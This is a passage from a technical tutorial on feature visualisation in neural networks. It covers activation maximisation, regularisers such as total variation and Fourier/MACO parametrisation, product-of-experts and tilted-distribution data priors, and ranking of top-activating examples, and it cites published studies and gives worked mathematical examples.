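Under a mild condition, this happens for almost every $x$. But Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit. In their experiments, they added noise images to the training set and penalised the network for being confident about them. Confidence on noise fell sharply, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same, so the task doesn't require a network to be confident about noise.

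Removing the problem altogether is harder. Hein and colleagues still found confident predictions close to the noise images they had trained on, so they then trained on the image near each one that drew the most confident prediction. Nguyen and colleagues had added fooling images to the training set as a separate class. On photographs, this lowered the median confidence that evolutionary search could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%, partly because the new network had learned to recognise the style of the indirect encoding. On digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining, the search still found new fooling images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

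Another common defect is repetition. A synthetic image for "bell pepper" may show pieces of pepper scattered everywhere instead of one pepper. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the search may cause this, since it changes each pixel separately, and adding another patch of shiny green skin is easier than arranging a whole object. They also raise the possibility that the network has learned only the local cues. Some evidence supports this second explanation. In the fooling-image study, the team removed some of the repeated elements by hand, and the network's confidence fell slightly for many images. Those images came from the indirect encoding, which does not change pixels one at a time. Maximising a channel's mean instead of its maximum can add to the repetition, because every extra copy of the pattern raises the mean.

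The last cause is the network's architecture. Some convolutional layers move their kernel two pixels at a time to produce a smaller grid. A kernel three pixels wide then covers every second pixel in a row twice and the pixels in between once. Back-propagation adds up the contributions from all kernel positions, so the gradient tends to be larger at the pixels covered twice. *Feature Visualization* shows the resulting checkerboards for these strided layers and for pooling layers, which summarise small blocks of the grid. It describes both kinds of layer as an important part of the explanation, but says the high-frequency patterns are not fully understood.

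### Networks trained to resist adversarial changes

Adversarial training offers a way to compare these causes. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the training program first looks for the small change $\delta$ that increases the network's error $L$ most. It then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

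Engstrom and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 in this way and another in the ordinary way. They then maximised units in the last hidden layer of each by gradient ascent, with no penalty or other aid, starting from noise or randomly chosen photographs. The results from the ordinary network often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. The results from the adversarially trained network showed recognisable features, and each of its units produced the same kind of feature from different starting images. That feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

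The two networks had the same strided layers, and the search used the same objective and pixel-wise steps, so none of these can be enough to make the maxima unreadable. The weights matter too, which supports the view that ordinary training leaves too much undetermined. Adversarial training only involves small changes to real images, yet it also improved searches that started from noise.

Engstrom and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not measure how many units were readable. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy somewhat. More importantly for interpretation, it produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone who wants to understand an existing one.

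### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

For an existing network, one has to change the search. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty $R(x)$, called a regulariser, from the activation:

$$x^* = \underset{x}{\arg\max}\; \left[s(x) - \lambda R(x)\right]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Each choice of $R$ is implicitly a rough guess about which images are likely.

A norm penalty, $R(x) = \|x\|^2$, discourages extreme pixel values. When Nguyen and colleagues added one to their gradient ascent, the images became more recognisable and the network's confidence fell slightly. But rearranging an image's pixels doesn't change its norm, so neither this penalty nor the fixed norm in Erhan and colleagues' objective favours a smooth picture over noise with the same pixel values.

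Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced for this purpose in 2015, targets the noise directly by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_{\text{TV}}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left(|x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|\right)$$

For a row of five pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the differences add up to 4. For 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which has a single edge, they add up to 1. The penalty is therefore much larger for noise than for an outline, though it is still larger for an outline than for a flat area.

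Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect, since fine detail remains only if the gradient keeps restoring it. Both methods also weaken genuine edges, though a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, reduces this side effect somewhat. Blurring the gradient instead of the image slows the growth of fine detail without preventing it.

Random transformations are meant to suppress patterns that activate the unit only if every pixel is in exactly the right place. Before each step, the program applies a random shift, rotation or rescaling $\tau$ to the image, so that the search maximises the average activation $\mathbb{E}_\tau[s(\tau(x))]$. A checkerboard that lines up with a strided layer's grid may lose its effect when it moves by one pixel, whereas a dog's face remains recognisable. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to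 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Even small transformations were very effective, especially when combined with a method that reduces high frequencies.

### Fourier parametrisation and MACO

The method that *Feature Visualization* combines with these transformations is a Fourier parametrisation. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole image to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Natural images have most of their energy in the broad waves. The program therefore optimises a set of wave coefficients $z$, multiplies each by a weight $w$ that is smaller for finer waves, and converts the result back into an image:

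$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

With plain gradient ascent on $z$, each wave in the image grows at a rate proportional to $w^2$, so a fine wave with a weight of 0.1 grows 100 times more slowly than a broad wave with a weight of 1 and the same gradient. The article treats colour similarly, by optimising combinations of red, green and blue that are uncorrelated in photographs.

Unlike a penalty, this leaves the objective and its maxima unchanged, but it alters the path the search takes and therefore which maximum it is likely to reach. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method does more than speed up the search. The images keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so the search stops before it has finished. However, the parametrisation seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even without other regularisers.

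Fel and colleagues found that the recipe worked poorly on larger and newer networks, however many transformations they used. They applied it to all 1,000 class outputs of a vision transformer and averaged the frequency spectra of the resulting images. Fine waves were much stronger than in photographs, but this did not happen with older networks such as VGG. They argue that in deep networks the gradient eventually overcomes the smaller weights on fine waves.

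Their own method, magnitude constrained optimisation or MACO, removes that possibility. Every wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over a set of natural images $\mathcal{D}$ and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^* = \underset{\varphi}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[s\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

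MACO's focus on phase draws on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. The only random transformations it needs are added noise and a crop that keeps about a quarter of the image on average.

The team synthesised images for 500 ImageNet classes on each of three networks and showed them to six other classifiers. For ResNetV2, these classifiers recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of MACO's images, compared with 20% to 64% for the 2017 recipe. For a vision transformer, they recognised it in 48% to 84% of MACO's images, compared with 25% to 62% for the 2017 recipe. The team also used FID, a standard score where lower is better, to measure the distance between the synthetic images and real photographs of the same classes. The gain was small, from 257.8 to 241.7 on the vision transformer and from 318.2 to 312.7 on ResNetV2. All these scores are for output classes,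 so they do not measure how well MACO works on hidden units.

MACO's results depend heavily on its random transformations. When Fel and colleagues removed its crops and noise on a third network, FlexiViT, its FID rose from about 208 to 324.5. The 2017 parametrisation without its own transformations scored slightly better, at 312.5, so fixing the magnitudes seems to help mainly when combined with the transformations. Fel and colleagues also warn that an image may need unnatural frequencies to reveal something odd about a network, in which case MACO would hide the oddity.

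None of these methods does much to organise the image as a whole. Total variation compares neighbouring pixels, and blurring mixes them. MACO's constraint covers the entire image, but an image with natural magnitudes and random phases satisfies it perfectly and contains no object. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the hand-made regularisers up to 2019 effectively matched only the local statistics of photographs. They also list attempts to produce one coherent object, such as concentrating the changes near the centre or starting from an average of training photographs. These helped somewhat but added more settings to tune, and the results still looked far from real.

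### Newer networks and sparse autoencoder features

Later results on transformers are mixed. Zhu and Cangelosi applied the 2017 approach, which combines the Fourier parametrisation with random transformations, to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. For the "ladybird" output, all four produced red and black spots, so the approach does not fail completely on transformers. However, ViT-B/16 gave more diffuse images without clear outlines, and MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to repeat the same insect many times. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that larger networks are harder to visualise, but their largest network was also their only transformer, so the comparison can't separate size from architecture. *VITAL* (2025), which aligns the synthetic image's statistics with those of real images, reports better results than MACO.

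Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied a Fourier parametrisation to V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer vision transformer. A second model, TRIBE v2, predicts human brain activity from V-JEPA 2's activations. Bladon and Bent maximised the predicted activity of whole brain regions rather than the activations of V-JEPA 2's hidden units. They optimised only the broader waves, on a 64-by-64 grid, and enlarged the result to 256 by 256 pixels. All the searches for a region that responds to faces produced features such as eyes and noses, while those for a region that responds to places produced only parallel lines.

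The best grey image raised the face region's predicted activity to 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. This does not show whether a network processes such an extreme image as it processes a photograph. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the predicted activity hardly changed, but fine, noise-like texture appeared over the face. Starting at low resolution and adding finer detail later made the image more specific to the face region, presumably because this fixed the overall layout first.

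The same remedies can work on sparse autoencoder features. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used a norm penalty, total variation and random transformations to visualise a feature in ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network. The image started as noise, then developed round shapes and finally the dimpled surface of a golf ball. This is only one example, and it is a rather easy one because the network distinguished only ten classes, "golf ball" was one of them, and the feature came from the layer just before the output.

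Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, worked on a harder case, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. It works on a compressed version of the image, so they optimised that version and then decoded it. In early layers, even a simple search gave clear pictures. In the deeper layer they studied, every search that started from noise ended in noise, for all six ordinary channels and all six sparse autoencoder features they tested. They solved this by starting the search from an image that the generator had produced with the chosen feature turned up. They compared the two starting points before tuning most of the regularisers, so searches from noise might have done better with the full set.

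With these starting images, many autoencoder features produced recognisable pictures, including human figures, roses and cables. Ordinary channels mostly produced mixtures, such as fur combined with eyes, paws and feathers. The starting images do not seem to explain the difference, at least for the two features the paper examines most closely, because those features started from images that were mostly plain and uninformative. One of the two responds to diagonal compositions. This pattern was clear in the synthetic images but is hard to spot in the feature's top-activating examples because their subjects vary so much.

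The best regularisers differed between ordinary channels and autoencoder features. Reducing the high frequencies in the gradient gave better or equally good pictures in nearly every comparison, and mild random transformations helped both kinds of unit. Total variation and gradient blurring improved the pictures for ordinary channels but not for autoencoder features, which were very sensitive to smoothing. Stronger transformations turned one feature's muddy texture into cables, which also appear in its top-activating examples. Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose all these settings by eye, from a small number of units in one layer, so other networks may well need different ones.

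## Adding a model of the data: the "expert"

Total variation, blurring and the other remedies above rely on simple assumptions about photographs, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A more general approach is to fit a probability model to real data and add it to the objective. The search is then for an input that both activates the unit strongly and is likely under the model. Researchers sometimes call this model an "expert", a term from earlier work on combining probability models.

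### Products of experts

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, combined several fairly simple models of the same data by multiplying their probabilities. He called each model, which has hidden variables of its own, an expert. If $f_m(x)$ is the probability that expert $m$ gives to the input $x$, the combined model is

$$p(x) = \frac{\prod_m f_m(x)}{\sum_{c} \prod_m f_m(c)}$$

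The sum in the denominator runs over all possible inputs $c$ and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A mixture, the more familiar way to combine models, averages their probabilities. Suppose there are four kinds of image: photographs of boats, photographs of faces, static that a classifier labels "boat", and other static. One expert assigns 45% to each of the two kinds that the classifier labels "boat" and 5% to each of the others. A second expert assigns 45% to each kind of photograph and 5% to each kind of static. Averaging their probabilities gives photographs of boats 45%, no more than either expert alone, while multiplying them and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives photographs of boats 81%.

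Each expert in this example puts 55% of its probability on images other than photographs of boats, but the product is still quite accurate because the two experts make different mistakes. Hinton pointed out that when experts differ in this way, their product can fit the data well even if each one is poor by itself. In a model of handwritten digits, one expert could handle the rough overall shape while others ensure that small patches contain proper pieces of stroke. In a model of sentences, one expert could enforce tense agreement and another subject-verb agreement.

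The denominator makes such models hard to train, because it changes with the experts' parameters and summing over all possible images is infeasible. A search over inputs avoids this difficulty because the experts are already trained, so the denominator is the same for every $x$ and doesn't affect which input is best.

### The expert objective

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, used Hinton's idea to describe activation maximisation. They wrote the probability of an image $x$ together with a label $y$ as

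$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

and read the right-hand side as a product of two experts. The factor $p(y \mid x)$ checks a condition, for example that the network classifies the image as a cardoon, a plant related to the artichoke. The factor $p(x)$ checks that the image is realistic. Without a good $p(x)$, the search can end at a fooling image.

This stretches Hinton's definition a little, since $p(y \mid x)$ is a distribution over labels, not images, but Hinton had noted that a factor only needs to be positive. If one draws images from $p(x)$ and keeps each with probability $p(y \mid x)$, the remaining images follow the distribution given by the product, $p(x \mid y)$.

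Montavon and colleagues use the word "expert" for $p(x)$ alone. They start from the objective $\log p(\omega \mid x) - \lambda\|x\|^2$, where $\omega$ is an output class. For photographs, it tends to produce mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. They then replace the penalty with the expert:

$$x^* = \underset{x}{\arg\max}\; \left[\log p(\omega \mid x) + \log p(x)\right]$$

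The sum in brackets equals $\log p(x \mid \omega)$ plus a constant, by the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule in the first section. So $x^*$ is the most likely input given the class.

Montavon and colleagues add that this holds only "up to modeling errors". These errors matter more in a search than in most uses of a model, because the search moves towards inputs that either model scores too highly. The expert reduces the effect of the classifier's errors far from its training data, but it may itself give too high a probability to some unrealistic images.

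The two terms also differ in scale. Raising the classifier's confidence from 90% to 99% adds less than 0.1 to $\log p(\omega \mid x)$, and going from 99% to 100% adds only 0.01. But $\log p(x)$ can easily change by hundreds when an image has thousands of pixels. So once the classifier is fairly confident, the expert determines most of the image's appearance. Nguyen and colleagues weighted the gradients of the two terms separately and found that this worked better than a single shared weight.

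As an example of an expert, Montavon and colleagues use a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, a version of Hinton's machine for continuous pixel values:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_j \log\left(1 + e^{w_j^\top x + b_j}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top C^{-1} x + \text{constant}$$

Here $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and constant of the machine's hidden unit $j$, and $C$ is a matrix that sets how widely the pixel values spread. Restricted Boltzmann machines are themselves products of experts, with one expert per hidden unit. The gradient makes it clear how this one influences the search:

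$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} = \sum_j \sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j)\, w_j - C^{-1}x$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The last term pulls the pixel values towards zero. The sum adds the filter $w_j$ of each hidden unit in proportion to how strongly the current image activates that unit. If the machine has learned filters for pen strokes, a faint trace of a stroke tends to grow into a complete one. Noise that matches none of the filters fades.

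Montavon and colleagues compared three objectives on a three-layer network that classifies MNIST digits. The first used a norm penalty that kept the image close to the average training image of its class. The second used a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine as the expert, and the third searched the inputs of a generative model instead of pixels. The network classified every image with full certainty, but only the expert and the generative model gave sharp, realistic digits.

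The comparison shows that the network's confidence doesn't indicate how realistic an image is. But the demonstration is small, and the team used simple data and judged the results by eye. They say photographs would require a more complex model of the data. The norm penalty also relied on the average image of each class, which one can't compute for a hidden unit because its inputs have no labels.

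### Applying the objective to a hidden unit

For a hidden unit, something has to take the place of $p(\omega \mid x)$. One option is the softmax across the layer, as in the first section. If $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, the objective becomes

$$a_i(x) - \log \sum_j e^{a_j(x)} + \log p(x)$$

The middle term lowers the score of images that also activate other units in the layer. Nguyen and colleagues give an example from the output layer in their survey, where maximising the unit for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the unit for "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. The impala unit's activation can even be higher. With the softmax, the search has to find features that distinguish a hartebeest from an impala.

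It is important to maximise the logarithm of the softmax and not the softmax itself. Writing $s_i$ for the softmax value of unit $i$, the two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \log s_i}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x} = s_i\, \frac{\partial \log s_i}{\partial x}$$

At the start of a search, $s_i$ is often tiny. If it is 0.0001, the gradient of the softmax is 10,000 times smaller than that of its logarithm, and the search hardly moves. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may be why earlier researchers had poor results with the softmax and maximised the raw activation instead.

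The softmax suits output classes better than hidden units. Training a classifier makes the softmax of its output layer approximate the probability of each label, but it does nothing comparable for a hidden layer. Hidden units also do not compete with each other, so units for fur, snouts and eyes can all be active in a photograph of a dog. An objective that penalises the fur unit while maximising the snout unit may produce a hairless snout. This may help show how the two units differ, but it distorts the picture of which inputs activate the snout unit in practice.

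### The tilted distribution

The other option uses the activation directly and involves no other units. One multiplies the data distribution by an exponential of the activation:

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[e^{\beta s(x)}\right]$$

This is called a tilted distribution. It is again a product of two experts, and $Z(\beta)$ makes the total probability 1. At $\beta = 0$ it is the data distribution. As $\beta$ grows, more probability moves to inputs with high activations. The expert objective is a special case, since setting $\beta = 1$ and replacing $s(x)$ with $\log p(\omega \mid x)$ gives $p(x \mid \omega)$.

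The exponential may look arbitrary, but there is a good reason for it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for a distribution $q$ of images whose average activation is at least some level $m$ and which otherwise stays as close as possible to the data distribution. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log q(x) - \log p(x)\right]$$

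This is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $q$ gives any probability to inputs that are impossible under $p$.

To find the closest distribution, take any candidate $q$ and split the difference between the logarithms into two parts:

$$\log q(x) - \log p(x) = \left[\log q(x) - \log q_\beta(x)\right] + \left[\log q_\beta(x) - \log p(x)\right]$$

By the definition of $q_\beta$, the last part equals $\beta s(x) - \log Z(\beta)$. Averaging over $q$ gives

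$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[s(x)] - \log Z(\beta)$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and the average activation is at least $m$. Hence, for any $\beta \ge 0$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \ge \beta m - \log Z(\beta)$$

No candidate can be closer to the data than this bound allows. If we choose $\beta$ so that the average activation under $q_\beta$ is exactly $m$, the tilted distribution reaches the bound. It is the only distribution that does, because the first term is zero only when $q = q_\beta$.

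In principle, a program can easily find the right $\beta$ by trying a value and adjusting it up or down, because the average activation under $q_\beta$ never falls as $\beta$ increases. If ordinary images have an average activation of $m$ or more, the right value is $\beta = 0$.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 0 on 90% of photographs, 1 on 9% and 2 on the remaining 1%, so its average activation is 0.11. A tilt, which weights each photograph by $e^{\beta a}$ where $a$ is its activation, raises the average to 1.1 when $e^\beta = 11$, or $\beta \approx 2.4$. Multiplying the three shares by 1, 11 and 121 and rescaling gives 29%, 32% and 39%, with a KL divergence from the data of 1.51. A cut-off that discards all photographs with an activation of 0 also gives an average of 1.1, but its divergence is 2.30. Zhou and colleagues prove that a cut-off never has a lower divergence than a tilt with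 the same average activation.

It is less clear whether the tilt is also a better interpretation. In this example, 29% of the images under the tilted distribution do not activate the unit at all, whereas the cut-off leaves only images that do. Zhou and colleagues measure how understandable a set of images is by its closeness to natural images, and the tilt is optimal by that measure. They acknowledge that it can favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural inputs that are important for the network.

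### Penalties as data priors

The same reasoning shows what the penalties in the last section assume about the data. Exponentials preserve order, so the image that maximises $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ also maximises

$$e^{s(x)} \times e^{-\lambda R(x)}$$

This is a tilted distribution with $\beta = 1$ and a data prior proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. Each penalty therefore corresponds to a particular expert, and the maximum is the most probable image under the tilted distribution.

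With the norm penalty $R(x) = \|x\|^2$, the prior is $e^{-\lambda\|x\|^2}$. This is a Gaussian distribution in which every pixel varies independently around zero with variance $1/(2\lambda)$. Nguyen and colleagues write the resulting search, with a suitable scaling of $\lambda$, as

$$x \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,x + \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial x}$$

With a norm penalty as the expert, each step fades the image slightly towards grey (zero, the average image), and the gradient adds whatever makes the chosen label more likely. The most probable image under this prior is plain grey, which explains the mostly grey pictures that Montavon and colleagues describe. But an image drawn at random from the prior has independent pixels, so it looks like static. Because static is typical under this prior, the norm penalty does little to reduce noise.

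Total variation is a more useful expert. Under its prior, each unit of difference between neighbouring pixels multiplies the probability by $e^{-\lambda}$. The row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has three more units of difference than the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, so at $\lambda = 1$ the first row is about 20 times less likely.

Some other methods fit the same description. Using no penalty treats all images as equally likely. The fixed norm in Erhan and colleagues' objective makes all images with that norm equally likely, and MACO does the same for all images with the chosen wave magnitudes. Blurring is harder to express as a formula for $p(x)$, so Nguyen and colleagues treat it as an operation on the image before each gradient step. They also count random shifts and rotations as priors, though these could equally be seen as changing the other factor, since they replace the activation with its average over several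 versions of the image.

Treating a penalty as a prior also helps show where a feature of the picture may have come from. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a picture made with a total variation penalty is smooth, the smoothness may reflect the penalty and not the unit.

### A worked example in 784 dimensions

We usually can't calculate the tilted distribution exactly, but we can for a very simple unit and data distribution. Suppose each input has 784 values, as many as an MNIST digit has pixels, and the values are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that the unit is linear, $s(x) = w^\top x$, with a weight vector $w$ of length 1. Its activation on real data then also has mean 0 and variance 1.

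Nearly all inputs of this kind have a norm close to $\sqrt{784} = 28$. *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2019) describes such data as lying in a thin shell. For variance 1, the norm typically differs from 28 by only about 0.7, so 28 is the natural choice for Erhan and colleagues' fixed norm. The best input at that norm is $28w$, which has an activation of 28. The chance that a random input has an activation of 28 or more is about one in $10^{172}$.

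Tilting the data distribution gives

$$q_\beta(x) \propto e^{-\|x\|^2/2 \,+\, \beta w^\top x} \propto e^{-\|x - \beta w\|^2/2}$$

This is the original distribution with its centre moved from zero to $\beta w$. With $\beta = 4$, the most probable input is $4w$. Its activation is 4, which is high but possible for real data. Its norm is also only 4, so it would look like a very faint image, with the same pattern as $28w$ at one seventh of the contrast.

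Random samples from the same tilted distribution also have activations around 4, but their norms are around 28, like those of real inputs. Only about 2% of a sample's squared norm lies along $w$, and the rest is variation that doesn't affect the unit.

For comparison, if a million real inputs are run through the unit, the highest activation is about 4.9. Only about 3% of that input's squared norm lies along $w$, so a person looking at it would see almost nothing of the pattern. Averaging the 100 inputs with the highest activations makes the pattern much easier to see, because the irrelevant parts mostly cancel out while the shared part remains.

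| Input | Activation | Norm | Share of squared norm along $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum at norm 28 | 28 | 28 | 100% |
| Most probable input, $\beta = 4$ | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Typical sample, $\beta = 4$ | about 4 | about 28 | about 2% |
| Best of a million real inputs | about 4.9 | about 28 | about 3% |
| Average of the top 100 of a million | about 4 | about 5 | about two thirds |

The most probable input is so unlike the samples because, although probability density is highest at the centre, there is vastly more volume further out. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 784 tosses is all heads, yet practically every sequence that occurs has around 470 heads. Zhou and colleagues give a bound for Gaussian data which implies that, in 784 dimensions, less than one input in $10^{47}$ has a norm below 14.

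The effect also occurs in models of real images. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and looked for the images to which these models give the highest density. It found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. These images had higher densities than the models' ordinary samples. Density was related to the amount of detail in an image, measured by the size of its compressed file.

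So a better expert does not by itself make the expert objective return a typical photograph. Maximising the objective gives the most likely input, which in high dimensions can lack the detail that every real example has. One way around this is to draw samples instead, as Nguyen and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both do. But the linear unit shows that a typical input need not be informative. The inputs $28w$ and $4w$, which no dataset would contain, show exactly what the unit responds to, which a single realistic sample obscures.

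In this example the data prior changed only the contrast of the best input, because the data varied equally in all directions. Photographs vary more in some directions than in others. If the data have a covariance matrix $C$, which records how much and in what combinations the pixels vary, the most probable input under the tilted distribution is $\beta C w$ instead of $\beta w$. Suppose the unit gives equal weight to a broad wave and a fine one, which have variances of 100 and 1 in the data. Maximisation at a fixed norm produces an input with both waves at equal strength, while the data prior makes the broad wave 100 times stronger than the fine one.

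Both pictures are correct. The unit is equally sensitive to the two waves, but on real data the broad wave causes about 99% of the variance in its activation. The prior therefore moves the picture from inputs that could activate the unit towards inputs that usually do.

### How closely the expert should fit the data

Montavon and colleagues distinguish four cases, ranging from no expert to one that fits its training data too closely. The table illustrates them with a network that recognises boats and a search that can choose among four images. It gives invented values of the classifier's term and the expert's term in each case.

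| Image | $\log p(\text{boat} \mid x)$ | No expert | Underfitted expert | Well-fitted expert | Overfitted expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | −0.001 | 0 | −50 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Jumbled pieces of boats | −0.02 | 0 | 0 | −300 | −1,000 |
| New photograph of a boat | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Training photograph of a face | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without an expert, the search maximises only the classifier's term and selects static. An underfitted expert models the data only roughly. In this example it penalises unnatural colours, which rules out static but not a jumble of hulls and sails, so the search selects the jumble. The well-fitted expert also penalises unrealistic arrangements, so the search selects a photograph of a boat.

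An overfitted expert gives high probability to its training images and very little to anything else, including new photographs. Its $p(x)$ varies so much between images that the classifier has little effect, and the search mostly maximises $p(x)$. In this example, it returns a face.

The best expert depends on what the picture is for. Someone checking the network for faults would want to see the jumble, because it suggests that the network makes little use of how the parts of a boat fit together. The well-fitted expert hides this. Montavon and colleagues therefore say that a slightly underfitted expert, such as one that favours natural colours, can be enough for checking a model, and they advise especially against an overfitted one.

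Researchers also use networks to learn about the world, for example a chemical or biological system that a network predicts accurately. They already trust the network on real data and want to know what typical members of a class look like. Montavon and colleagues say that the main thing to avoid for this purpose is underfitting the expert. An underfitted expert could lead researchers to an input that the network scores highly but that lies far from any real case.

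Two cases in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues show that the advice on faults needs qualifying. In the first, the team trained CaffeNet on photographs with their colour channels swapped, to imitate a programming error that accuracy scores might not reveal. The synthetic images had the swapped colours, which revealed the error. An expert that favours natural colours, the example Montavon and colleagues recommend, would have made the error harder to see. Even a weak expert can hide a fault that affects the property it constrains.

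In the second case, the team found a fault despite using a realistic prior. They searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and obtained branches without birds. When they removed the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned a bird. Branches without birds are common, so even a well-fitted expert would allow such images. A strong expert hides only the faults that never appear on realistic inputs.

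For hidden units the choice is less clear, because no label shows whether a unit is right or wrong. A strong expert is useful for learning what the unit does on ordinary inputs, while a weak one is better for finding what else could activate it, though the result may be unreadable. In either case it can be hard to tell whether something in the picture comes from the unit or from the expert, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that this may become harder as the prior becomes more powerful.

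The limit of overfitting is the empirical distribution, which gives equal probability to every example in a dataset and none to anything else. With this expert, no example has the advantage in probability that the face had in the table, so the search returns the example in the dataset that activates the unit most.

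## Limiting the search to real examples

The empirical distribution is the strictest data prior, because it rules out every input outside a chosen dataset. If the dataset consists of the examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the search becomes

$$x^* = \underset{x \in \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}}{\arg\max}\; s(x)$$

When the search is limited to real examples, a program can solve it exactly by computing the unit's activation on each example and sorting the results. This needs no gradient, starting image or step size. The weight given to the prior doesn't matter either, because the prior has the same value for every example. Researchers usually look at the first $k$ examples in the sorted list, which are called the unit's top-activating examples.

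### Ranking images and texts

For images, the program runs the dataset through the network and reduces each channel's grid of activations to one number, such as the maximum or the sum. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, point out that in a sum, negative activations in one part of the grid can cancel out a strong response elsewhere. One pass over the data covers every unit, because the program only has to keep a running list of the $k$ highest-scoring images for each.

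The program then crops each image to the region that affects the unit, called its receptive field. The network's architecture determines which pixels could affect a given cell of the grid, but many of them have almost no influence. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, therefore measured the region. They covered an 11-by-11-pixel patch at about 5,000 positions in each of a unit's top images and recorded how much the activation changed each time. They then aligned the resulting maps on the position of the strongest response and averaged them. In the last pooling layer of a scene classifier, the theoretical region was 195 pixels wide, but the measured one was about 72.

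For text, the program records the unit's activation on every token, ranks passages by their highest activation, and shows the words around the peak with the active tokens marked. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) took 32-token passages from a sample of 10 million tokens, and expected passages this short to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. About 15% of the 131,000 features in one sparse autoencoder were never active in the sample, so there were no examples to show for them.

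### Early studies of image networks

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, displayed the nine strongest activations of each channel in an ImageNet classifier. They objected that Erhan and colleagues' method gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an input that leave the activation high. Nine examples show some of these changes. Second-layer channels responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours. Some fourth-layer channels responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some fifth-layer channels responded to whole objects, such as keyboards, in various poses.

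Next to each image patch, Zeiler and Fergus placed a picture of the structure in the patch that had caused the activation. To make this picture, they kept the chosen activation, set all others in the layer to zero, and ran the layers in reverse down to the pixels. The top patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the pictures showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background. To check the technique, they moved a grey square across several photographs. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the picture.

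To find out what units learn from scenes, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues compared a network trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene with an otherwise identical one trained on ImageNet's objects. For each unit, online workers looked at the 60 images with the highest activations, cropped to the active regions. They named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple colours to whole scenes. To catch careless answers, the team included three images that did not activate the unit and rejected any submission that failed to mark them.

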